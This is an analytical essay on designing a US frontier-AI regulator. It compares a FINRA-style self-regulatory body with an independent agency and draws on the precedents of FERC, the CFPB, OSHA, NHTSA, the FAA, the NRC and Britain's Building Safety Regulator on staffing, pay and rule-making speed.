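Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. An independent candidate would need majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independents to join the board, and the supervisor could veto the winner. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but the voting rule would also give the industry a veto. On a board with ten industry governors, five could block any candidate by withholding their votes.

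Thomas's plan for rule-making fixes a weakness in NERC's arrangement. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but can't write the standard itself if NERC's proposal is poor. Under the plan, the supervisor could request a rule by a statutory deadline and impose its own if the industry's response was inadequate. Developers would have a reason to act, because they would rather draft a rule than have one imposed on them. The threat depends on the supervisor being willing to carry it out and having the staff to write a good rule. A president who opposed regulation could prevent both.

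The body's examiners would audit developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and models would have to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff used them. The levy on computing providers, described earlier, would pay for this. The levy may dilute developers' influence less than Thomas expects, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell much of the world's cloud computing and also build frontier models or own stakes in companies that do.

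Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency the same advantages, including high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. But he argues that Congress never does so for direct regulators, while it has repeatedly done so for self-regulatory organisations.

### How much power a private body may hold

*Trump v. Slaughter* made a private rule-making body more attractive, because the president's power to dismiss agency heads does not extend to the governors of a private corporation. Thomas would let only the board remove its members and would give them staggered terms of more than four years, so that their terms outlast a president's.

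The limit comes from another constitutional rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to private parties without adequate government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission set them.

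Courts disagree about how much control the government must have over a private rule-maker. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing under the FTC. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against the arrangement in 2022 because the FTC could reject the authority's rules but not change them. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them, but appeals courts then split over enforcement. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back to them to reconsider. The supervisor in Thomas's proposal could edit rules, which should satisfy the stricter judges. That power would also let a politically motivated supervisor interfere with the rules, so Thomas would limit edits to listed subjects and let courts review them.

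Urgent decisions are harder to fit within the limit. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A developer kept off the market because its model failed a private body's tests could make a similar argument. The safest answer is again to have the private body test models and have an official whom the president can dismiss issue any order that blocks a model.

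The board could also lose its private status. In 2010 the Supreme Court contrasted the PCAOB with ordinary self-regulatory organisations because the government had created it and appointed its members. Under Thomas's proposal, the first independent governors would be named in the statute or chosen by a selection committee that includes the supervisor. A 1995 case about Amtrak suggests that a single round of appointments would not end the board's private status, because the Court stressed the government's permanent power to appoint most of Amtrak's directors. Congress would still be wise to end the government's role in appointments after the first terms.

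### Objections from the Council on Foreign Relations

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, accept that a body modelled on FINRA could work but think the proposals leave the hardest problems unsolved. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the bond issuers who paid for credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They also doubt that a public majority is enough, because public members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

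Thomas's independent majority and levy address part of this. The remaining disagreement is about who drafts the rules. Thomas wants member companies to lend engineers to the technical committees that write them. Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money away from that work and spend it on shared testing tools. Institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would run the evaluations. The Nguyen proposal is better protected from capture, but Thomas's would probably produce rules sooner. None of them explains how to get both.

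Thomas has the better answer on access to models. Developers now grant access by agreement, one release at a time. Compulsory membership and examinations would make access a legal duty, but only after Congress acted. Until then, he suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary body and favour its members in federal purchasing, though developers would be free to withdraw. As a useful backstop, Hadfield (2026) proposes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that developers be required to register frontier models confidentially with the government, and that business customers face penalties for using unregistered ones. The government would then have some knowledge of the models that didn't depend on the private body.

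How such a body would handle secret findings is mostly unresolved. The results of a test that shows how a model could break into a power grid are themselves dangerous, and FINRA has never had to handle anything like them. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. Thomas discusses security clearances mainly as a reason to exclude foreign firms. But the executive branch grants clearances, and courts seldom review a refusal, so a president who couldn't dismiss a governor might still be able to keep that governor from seeing the most important results.

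AI tests are immature, and neither plan can solve that. A FINRA examiner can compare a customer's account with the firm's records and see that money is missing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks saturate, results come with unreported uncertainty, and a model can change after it passes. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state openly that early results are provisional. Thomas would require models to pass a set of tests before use, which assumes that the tests measure the danger. If they don't, a pass from an official-looking body could make a dangerous model seem safe, just as good credit ratings once made bad mortgage bonds seem safe.

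Allied governments may also refuse to accept the decisions of a body that American companies fund. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for those governments and for public interest groups, while Thomas looks to later agreements in which each country tests its own developers and recognises the others' approvals. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulatory organisations can be one part of AI regulation but never all of it (Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*). The record of FERC and NERC supports this, since NERC, the industry body, moved quickly only after FERC, the public agency, had decided that it must.

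## Hiring technical staff and getting a new agency running

Mark Thomas argues for a private body partly because a new independent agency "could take years to stand up" and because Congress does not let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that a good AI engineer costs. He is right about pay. Whether he is right about time depends on whether "stand up" means opening or making decisions, because agencies have often opened within a year and then taken much longer to decide anything.

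### From signature to first decision

A new agency has no staff, offices or procedures on the day the president signs its statute. A head who needs Senate confirmation may take a year or more to arrive, so the statute has to let somebody else hire people and sign contracts in the meantime. For the CFPB, Dodd-Frank gave that job to the Treasury Secretary. Elizabeth Warren started building the agency as his adviser two months after the act passed.

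Staff who will see how a model could help someone build a weapon need rooms approved for classified work and security clearances, which often take more than half a year to get. They also need enough computing power to run the models, or a secure way to test them on the developers' machines.

Even creating a form for reporting test results takes time. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency normally has to take public comment twice, for 60 days and then 30, and get White House approval before it collects the same information from ten or more people. A reporting requirement in a general rule is treated as applying to at least ten people, even if only six companies have to comply.

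| Regulator | Law signed | Began work | Gap | First staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | October 1974 | January 1975 | 3 months | Mostly the old commission's regulatory staff |
| CPSC | October 1972 | May 1973 | 7 months | Largely transfers from the FDA and other agencies |
| PCAOB | July 2002 | April 2003 | 9 months | New hires |
| CFPB | July 2010 | July 2011 | 12 months | New hires and transfers |
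| Building Safety Regulator (England) | April 2022 | October 2023 | 17 months | Staff of an existing safety agency, with borrowed specialists |

The agency that got running fastest was mostly a renamed group of people already doing the job. An AI regulator built around CAISI's testers, as Thomas proposes, could start in a similar way.

Agencies can open long before they are fully regulating, though. The CPSC issued its first mandatory standard, for swimming pool slides, in 1976. The CFPB opened without a director, and until it had one it could not supervise nonbank companies such as payday lenders. President Obama filled the post in January 2012 without a Senate vote, and the bureau announced its first enforcement case that July, two years after the act. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing the main rules, about half the time the CFPB took to open.

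### What the government can pay

Most federal professionals are paid on the general schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each and a supplement for expensive areas. No salary on it may exceed Level IV of the separate scale for senior officials, which is $197,200 in 2026, according to the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). In Dallas, an employee in the top grade reaches that ceiling at step eight, as NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows. Around San Francisco, where many frontier developers hire, FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026) gives a supplement of 46.34 percent. An engineer in the top grade there reaches the ceiling at step three, so seven years or more of further experience add nothing to their salary.

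Thomas's pay benchmark for an engineer is about five times the ceiling, and it may already be too low. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff cost it an average of more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. That figure probably includes shares as well as salary.

Congress has exempted some agencies from the ceiling. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, it let the bank regulators set their own pay, and in 2002 it did the same for the SEC and the CFTC. It required the CFPB's pay to be comparable to the Federal Reserve's. These agencies can pay senior specialists well above $197,200, though far less than $1 million. For other agencies, OPM can approve up to $253,100 for a post that needs rare expertise, or more if the president agrees, but the law allows only 800 such posts across the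 government.

An exception can also take years to use. In December 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design its own pay system for cybersecurity staff, but the department did not launch it until November 2021.

Suppose an AI regulator received $100 million a year, the sum in the June 2026 House draft. It could employ at most 100 engineers at $1 million each, with nothing left for lawyers, computing or rent. The same money would cover 507 salaries at the general schedule ceiling, before pensions and health insurance. The agency might instead hire 20 engineers at $1 million each, which the ordinary pay rules would not allow, and 150 other people at a full cost of $300,000 each. That would total $65 million and leave $35 million for computing, secure offices and contractors.

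Some engineers will accept much lower pay to work for a regulator. It can give them a look inside every developer's models, which no single company can offer, and some people who have already made money in the industry want to do public work. The tax code helps a little, since officials who have to sell shares to take a government job can defer the capital gains tax. But an agency that relies on public spirit has to expect its engineers to leave after a short time.

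### The Tech Force

The government's latest attempt to hire technologists in bulk, the US Tech Force, started in December 2025. It offers two-year contracts at about $150,000 to $200,000 a year, mostly to early-career engineers, according to Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*. The Office of Personnel Management screens applicants centrally and passes names to agencies. Its head, Scott Kupor, hoped for a first cohort of 1,000, perhaps by the end of March.

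By late May the programme had made about 200 hires, but only ten had started work. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW, "I'm learning the government hiring process does take time" (*Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year*, 2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November.

OPM was circulating more than 700 names by April, so finding candidates does not seem to have been the main problem. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's cloud security programme, wrote in a post that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and he was put on leave for a time as a result.

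Even so, 500 people in eleven months is fast by federal standards. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. But 500 is few compared with the more than 16,500 IT workers the government has shed since President Trump took office, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

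An AI regulator would need fewer people than the Tech Force, but more senior ones, because somebody has to tell a developer's chief scientist when a test is inadequate. Federal policy leans toward junior staff instead. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early-career workers. Senior candidates are also hard for a personnel office to judge. Laura Gilbert, formerly the British government's head of AI, told a parliamentary committee that civil service hiring of technologists was "really hit and miss" and that she would not hire some of the people in senior technology posts (Computer Weekly, *Government needs to fix tech staff hiring process says Whitehall's AI boss*).

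The Tech Force borrows managers from companies. They take unpaid leave and keep their unvested shares. The Justice Department has approved this arrangement. It gets around the pay ceiling but suits a regulator badly. A criminal law still bars officials from handling matters that affect their finances, so an engineer with unvested shares in one frontier developer could not judge that company's model, or probably a rival's, without a waiver. An older law lets universities, non-profit organisations and state governments, but not companies, lend staff for up to two years at a time, with one extension. That makes it the safer route for an AI regulator, although universities have lost many of their AI specialists to the same companies.

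Keeping technical staff may be as hard as finding them. Erie Meyer, the CFPB's former chief technologist, said on a Lawfare podcast that those still at the bureau had been "fired, unfired, fired, unfired". She understood from court records that the technologists could not do work such as supervising big technology companies.

### Britain's Building Safety Regulator

In June 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) for residential buildings in England of at least seven storeys or 18 metres. Since October 2023, the BSR has had to approve the design before anyone can start building one or do major work on an existing one. This stage, which builders call Gateway 2, is much like the approval before release that some AI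 bills propose.

The BSR had plenty of notice, since the Health and Safety Executive, where the government had put the work, began preparing in 2020. But the regulator employed few of the specialists it needed. For each application it had to assemble a team of building inspectors, fire engineers and structural engineers, many of them on loan from local councils and fire services that had their own work to finish. Applications piled up while they waited for a team.

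The law gives the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight to decide on work on an existing one. In August 2025 the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks, according to Housing Today (2026), and the BSR was approving only 39 percent of applications. The delay was dangerous because the BSR also had to approve the removal of unsafe cladding. That December, a House of Lords committee found that residents were waiting for this work while leaseholders' costs rose (The Construction Index, *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*, 2025). The committee also criticised the BSR's unclear guidance and recommended taking smaller works out of its approval process.

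By then the government had replaced the BSR's leaders and promised more than 100 extra staff. A new Innovation Unit took over applications for new buildings in August 2025, with engineers and inspectors in one team. Early in 2026 the BSR left the Health and Safety Executive and became a separate body. A House of Commons committee spent 12 minutes considering the regulations for that move, as Lord Young of Cookham pointed out in Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025).

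| Median wait in weeks | 2025 | April to June 2026 | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 43 (August) | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| Cladding and other external repairs | 44 (November) | 35 | 32 | 8 |
| Internal refurbishment | no comparable figure | 28 | 30 | 8 |

The middle column uses quarterly data from the Building Safety Regulator (2026), and the November column uses its *Building control approval application data* (2026). Waits for new buildings have halved but are still well over the limit. Waits for refurbishments, which got less of the extra effort, are no shorter than in the spring, and the refurbishment queue grew from 952 to 1,116.

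The rise in the approval rate for new buildings, from 39 to 95 percent, is harder to interpret. Applicants may have learned what the BSR wants, since it reports that well-prepared applications move about 50 percent faster. The BSR may also have become more lenient. Weak applications can also drop out before they count toward the rate. Between April and June, 299 refurbishment applications were invalid or withdrawn, more than the 237 that received a decision. No new building approved under this system has yet reached the final inspection, so nobody knows whether the approvals were sound.

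Applicants also rushed to file before a levy on new housing took effect on 1 October 2026. Applications for new buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to 6 in October. AI developers would probably do the same before a licensing requirement took effect, by releasing models early or submitting a surge of applications to the new regulator.

### Why the CFPB staffed up faster

The CFPB had more than 700 employees by the end of 2011, about 17 months after its founding act. Its Federal Reserve funding and pay helped, and it also received staff from the agencies whose powers it took over. The BSR had longer to prepare than the CFPB, so time alone does not explain the difference in staffing. The CFPB employed its specialists directly, while the BSR's original design depended on other bodies to release theirs.

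The comparison is a little unfair to the BSR, because the CFPB could choose which lenders to examine first, and nobody had to wait for its permission to lend. The BSR had to answer every application from the first day, and late answers held up construction.

Congress could give an AI regulator some of the CFPB's freedom by starting it with reports and voluntary tests, and letting it block releases only once it has enough qualified reviewers. An outside body such as the GAO would need to certify that it does, or a president who disliked the law could withhold that power by keeping the agency small. Allowing a release when the review deadline passes has the same flaw, because models could then be released without review if the agency were understaffed.

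These questions of process have had little attention. In May and June 2025, George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics asked recent civil servants to imagine a federal digital regulator or an "FDA for AI" and work on its procedures. It reasoned that people who have worked in government know from experience how such processes succeed or fail (*Designing a New Digital Regulator*, 2025). In February 2026, the institute helped run a summit for experts who had proposed such agencies. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, counted more than 20 proposals and listed the questions still open, from funding to tests before release, but included none about hiring.

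### Doing the work with fewer people

The BSR now sends some applications to engineering firms in batches, while keeping oversight itself. The median time from a firm receiving a case to a decision is 12 to 14 weeks, excluding any earlier wait, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data May 2026* (2026). Contractors would help an AI regulator too, since they can pay market salaries. But few firms can test frontier models, and most of them would like work from the developers. The agency would need enough of its own staff to repeat a sample of the tests, and it would have to own the test materials, or it would lose its knowledge when the contract ended.

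The Energy Department's national laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons that no regulator could acquire by hiring, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already buys research from them. But they answer to the Energy Department, which also promotes nuclear power and has its own uses for AI. A regulator that depended on the laboratories would have to wait its turn for their help, unless the statute reserved it a share of their staff and computing time.

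AI tools could save the most labour. A developer's safety file may run to thousands of pages, and a model can compare it with earlier files overnight. Speakers at a 2025 conference stressed that "AI" covers everything from simple text analysis upwards (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Can AI Streamline Regulation and Reduce Compliance Burdens*, 2025). The risks depend on the task. Judging whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion is much harder than sorting public comments, and mistakes in that judgement may go unnoticed. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and within weeks some of them told CNN that it had invented studies. Models have improved a great deal since, but reviewers still need to check the sources themselves.

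A frontier AI regulator would also have a problem with suppliers, because the most capable tools come from the companies it would supervise. It might be using one developer's model to read a rival's secrets, or to assess the developer that made it. The agency could run several developers' models on government computers and compare their answers. If one of these were an open-weight model, which no company could withdraw, the agency could keep working when a developer changed its product or cut off access during a dispute, though the open model would be weaker.

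## How fast an agency can change its rules when the technology changes

A regulator with good engineers can still take years to change a rule. Someone has to notice that the technology has changed, judge how dangerous the change is, decide what to do, and make the decision binding on companies. Agencies lose time at each stage, and fixing the delay at one stage may not shorten the others.

The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX shows that an agency can take much longer to decide on a change than to put it into effect. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to revise their flight manuals. In December, its own analysis estimated that without a software fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the fix, and grounded them in March 2019, three days after the second crash.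 The grounding took effect the same day. The FAA had spent nearly all of the four and a half months since the Lion Air crash judging a risk it had already noticed and deciding what to do about it.

### Noticing

Companies usually learn of a problem before their regulator does. Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five days of finding a safety defect. Yet General Motors engineers knew about a faulty ignition switch for roughly a decade before the company began recalling the cars in 2014. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund linked it to 124 deaths. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating why the airbags were failing, but the agency didn't open an investigation.

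Regular access to the sites it regulates helps an agency update its rules. The law requires federal mine inspectors to visit every American mine at least twice a year. *Workplace Safety and Health* (GAO, 2012) reports that, according to the inspectors' agency, these visits keep its staff's knowledge current enough to write rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers more than eight million workplaces and inspects only a fraction of them. When it researches a new standard, its staff can generally visit only the sites whose owners agree.

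With so few developers to watch, a frontier AI regulator could have access more like the mine inspectors'. Under the confidential register that Hadfield proposes, developers would tell the government how much computation and data went into each frontier model, what tests they ran and what they know about its risks. They would not have to pass any test to register. The government could suspend a model's registration if, for example, one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that its rivals had not yet tested for. Because business customers would have to check the register, a suspension could take a model off the market quickly.

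### Ninety-three months for a workplace standard

GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. On average they took 93 months, or nearly eight years, from the first public notice to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds for construction workers, took 19 years. About 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a draft, so public comment on the draft accounts for less than half of the time.

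Much of OSHA's early work on a standard is judging whether employers can meet it and afford it, because courts have held that the agency must show both, industry by industry. Just preparing a survey to collect the data takes at least a year.

OSHA's decisions also take time because its political heads serve for about three years and new ones tend to change what the staff work on. In the late 1990s, nearly 50 full-time staff worked on a standard for strain injuries, instead of the usual five, which delayed other standards. Congress then overturned the strain injury standard under the Congressional Review Act.

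OSHA finished the fastest of the 58 rules in 15 months. The rule set or tightened exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that existing exposure was a significant risk and that the new limit would reduce that risk as far as feasible. Officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining so many standards again.

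Delays in setting safety standards lead to deaths. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health and labour, that a tighter limit on silica dust would save 60 workers a year by OSHA's estimate, and that the government had received the recommendation for it in 1974. OSHA issued the limit in 2016.

But OSHA is an extreme case. According to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, OSHA takes 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard and at least twice as long as other agencies. Deadlines seem to help. Nine of the 58 standards had a timetable from Congress or a court, and they took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. But Congress excused at least three of the nine from some usual procedures, and it probably sets timetables for the problems it cares most about, so the timetables don't explain the whole difference.

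### How car safety moved from standards to recalls

In 1966, Congress created the agency that became NHTSA, mainly to write standards that would force carmakers to build safer cars. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst described how the agency turned to recalling defective cars instead, and blamed the legal environment for the shift.

Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) recounts that NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. In 1972 a court accepted that the agency could require cars to protect passengers automatically, but sent the rule back because it didn't describe the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Judges also asked for real-world evidence that new equipment was practicable. Little such evidence existed, because the rules were supposed to bring the equipment into use.

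Recalls were far easier to defend. NHTSA only had to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a handful of times, without proving the cause or pointing to an accident. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles between 1966 and 1970 and more than 39 million between 1976 and 1980.

A recall restores a car to its own design but can't require a better one. When NHTSA tried to make General Motors recall cars whose rear wheels locked too early under braking, a court refused, partly because comparable cars from other makers were no better. Mechanical failure also causes few crashes. A federal study published in 2008 attributed only 130 of 5,471 crashes to the vehicle.

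The delay in requiring airbags probably caused the largest loss. NHTSA first proposed automatic protection in 1969, but airbags did not become standard in American cars until the 1990s. Mashaw and Harfst believe that the technology was ready for mass production many years before the requirement took effect, and that the delay led to thousands of deaths.

NHTSA returned to writing rules around 2000, mostly to require equipment that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control. The agency's head, Mark Rosekind, told senators in 2016 that some of these rules had still taken six, eight or ten years. He preferred a voluntary agreement on automatic emergency braking, which he expected to be three or four years faster than a rule, although the government could not enforce it.

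Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, disputed the claim that courts had driven NHTSA out of rule-making. The agency's car safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, and some were expensive. A study of the whole federal government found that agencies facing many lawsuits issued rules slightly faster than others. Coglianese thought falling public support, changing budgets and the completion of the basic standards better explained NHTSA's record. The page counts don't show whether the later rules made carmakers do anything new, which Mashaw and Harfst came to doubt. But Coglianese is right that the court losses coincided with other pressures, so the history can't establish how much delay the judges caused.

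### Special conditions and urgent orders in aviation

The FAA can deal with a new technology before it rewrites its general rules. When a manufacturer applies to certify an aircraft with a novel feature that the existing standards don't adequately cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for that design alone. These conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. The FAA usually publishes a draft for comment, but it doesn't have to work out what the conditions would mean for every other manufacturer.

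Boeing's 787 was the first large airliner to use lithium-ion main batteries. The FAA published draft conditions for them in April 2007 and final ones that October. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later a smoking battery forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours by then.

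The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive, which requires the owners of an aircraft type to correct an unsafe condition. The agency normally takes comments before issuing one, but an emergency directive binds owners as soon as they receive it. The FAA issued one on the day of the emergency landing, and American 787s stayed on the ground until it approved a redesigned battery installation in April. The special conditions had not prevented the fires, but the FAA corrected the mistake within months and without a new statute.

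An AI regulator could use both tools. If a developer submitted a model that kept learning after release, and the standard tests assumed that models stay the same, the regulator could write extra tests for that model and change its general rules later. This would be harder than in aviation because the FAA judges "equivalent safety" against general standards it already has, and an AI regulator would have to write those first. Another difficulty is that the FAA learns about novel features largely from the manufacturer, which is how it missed the change to the 737 MAX software.

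### Temporary orders

OSHA also has an emergency power, but has had little success with it. It can impose a temporary standard without notice and comment if workers face "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. Between 1971 and 1983 it issued nine, and federal courts blocked or struck down five of them, at least in part. One was a tighter limit on asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months under the limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain. OSHA issued no more emergency standards until 2021, and the Supreme Court blocked the best-known one from that year, on Covid vaccination and testing at large employers.

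The mine safety agency works under nearly the same wording, and nobody had challenged any of the five emergency standards it issued between 1987 and GAO's 2012 report. It oversees a single industry that its inspectors know well, which probably helps.

The length of a temporary order matters as well. OSHA has to replace an emergency standard with a permanent one within six months, although its permanent standards usually take years. The Drug Enforcement Administration has more time. It can place a new drug under temporary control 30 days after giving notice, if that is necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The order lasts two years, can be extended for a third, and can't be reviewed by courts. In 2018 the agency used this power against all substances chemically related to fentanyl at once, because traffickers kept altering the molecule to stay outside the list.

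That approach would suit a regulator of companies that can escape a rule by slightly altering a model. But an AI regulator should not be able to shut down a product for two years without court review. A fairer version would let the developer quickly challenge the order in court while the order stays in force.

### The rule for new kinds of reactor

Most American power reactors use ordinary water as coolant, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote its licensing rules with them in mind. A company with another design had to apply for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for that design. In January 2019 Congress told the commission to write a rule that would work for any reactor technology, and gave it until the end of 2027.

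| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From the act to a published draft | January 2019 to October 2024 | 69 |
| Public comment | October 2024 to February 2025 | 4 |
| Revision and final vote | February 2025 to March 2026 | 13 |
| Wait before the rule took effect | March to April 2026 | 1 |

Work on the draft took most of the time. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* counts dozens of public meetings and several advisory committee reviews. Staff sent a draft to the commissioners in March 2023, and the commissioners took a year to reply with changes. Some companies had called early versions unusable. Others complained that they were too rigid, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

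The commission finished 21 months before the deadline in the 2019 act, while also carrying out an order from President Trump to overhaul its regulations. The final rule relies more on analyses of risk and less on prescribed equipment. Officials forecast that it will cut reviews of reactor designs to 18 months or less and halve the cost of an application. TerraPower, whose reactor is cooled by liquid sodium, won its construction permit under the old rules without waiting for the new one. Exemptions from the old rules were a nuisance, but they gave companies with new designs a way to seek approval during the seven years that the general rule took.

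### Missed deadlines and what silence means

Congress set hundreds of deadlines for rules in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. About 280 of those deadlines had passed by July 2013, and agencies had issued final rules for fewer than four in ten of them, even counting late rules, according to a running tally by the law firm Davis Polk. Some rules took far longer, such as the SEC's rule requiring oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The SEC issued it in 2012, a court threw it out in 2013, the SEC issued another version in 2016, and Congress cancelled that one in 2017. The SEC issued a third version, which lasted, in December 2020, about ten years after the act and eight years after the first version.

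When an agency misses a deadline for a rule, usually nothing happens until somebody sues. But Congress can write a consequence into the statute. In 1984 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for treating hazardous waste before companies put it in landfills. If the EPA had not finished by May 1990, any listed wastes still without standards would have been banned from landfills. Companies that might otherwise have welcomed a delay had a strong reason to want the standards on time. The EPA finished on the last day. An AI statute could do something similar by making each developer's own published safety plan legally binding until the agency's rules arrived.

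The statute has to specify whether an agency's silence on an application counts as approval. In merger law it generally does. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and may go ahead after 30 days unless officials ask for more information, which pauses the waiting period. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement for frontier models in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out the usual weakness of this approach, which is that models could be released unreviewed if CAISI fell behind.

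Congress has changed what happens when the EPA is slow to review a new industrial chemical. Before 2016, a company could start production if the agency had not acted within 90 days of receiving its notice. Congress then required the EPA to make a safety finding first. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency had typically finished fewer than one in ten of these reviews within 90 days. A chemical nobody had properly examined could reach the market under the old rule, but the change meant a harmless one could wait for months because the office was short of staff.

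Neither default suits frontier models well. If silence means approval, a developer gains from submitting a confusing file late in the year. If silence means refusal, an agency can block a model without giving a reason. A statute could combine the two by letting the developer release an unreviewed model to a limited group of vetted customers once the deadline passes, and requiring the agency to explain publicly why it is late.

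### A threshold that goes out of date

Delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, falls about 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

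If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* days it has fallen by a factor of

*r*^(*t*/365).

With *r* = 13, that is a factor of about 1.4 in 45 days, 3.5 in 180 days and 47 in 18 months. The rate varied by subject, from 7-fold a year on games to 19-fold on mathematics. The table applies those rates to a task that costs $1,000 on the day a president signs an AI law.

| Annual fall in cost | After 45 days | After 180 days | After 18 months |
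|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | $787 | $383 | $54 |
| 13-fold | $729 | $282 | $21 |
| 19-fold | $696 | $234 | $12 |

Suppose a criminal wants to find and exploit a serious flaw in a hospital's network, and each attempt costs $1,000 when the law passes. If the regulator takes 18 months to write its first rule, the criminal can by then make 47 attempts for the same money. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, so the table probably understates the change for the newest abilities. Roodman and Bye warn that their figures are not exact and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs.

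A statute that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations can also become outdated. Nobody can calculate a new training threshold from the estimate, because it measures the cost of running a model, not of training one. But if smaller models can do for a few dollars what only the largest could do when Congress voted, some models with the same dangerous abilities will fall below the threshold. And as developers spend more on training, ordinary models will cross it and fill the regulator's queue.

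The agency therefore needs authority to raise or lower the threshold, and to replace it with a different measure. At Epoch AI's rate, costs would fall about 169-fold in the two years that Romney's 2024 bill allowed between recommendations to Congress. The FRONTIER Act would let an official change its thresholds, but Rep. Trahan's office describes only a power to increase them. Increasing them would ease the crowded queue but would not address small, dangerous models.

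Changing a rule can be slow even when an agency doesn't have to take comments first, because officials still need time to judge and decide. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments. Most agencies need "good cause" to do this, but export controls are exempt from the usual procedure. Within weeks the chip company Nvidia was offering a modified chip whose slower connections to other chips put it just under the limit. The department closed the gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule.

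Rules that state an outcome go out of date more slowly than rules that name a technology or a quantity of computing. An AI rule could require that no model, whatever its size, help an untrained person make a pathogen. The hard part is then the test, as NHTSA found with its crash dummy. Congress could make this easier by letting the agency set the outcome in a formal rule but revise the test on short notice and take comments afterwards.

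### The case for taking longer

Rulemaking procedure gives the people who must follow a rule a chance to show that it won't work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received 158 comments on its reactor rule and changed several provisions, including one on natural hazards. A faster process might have produced a rule that nobody could use, leaving companies to keep applying for exemptions.

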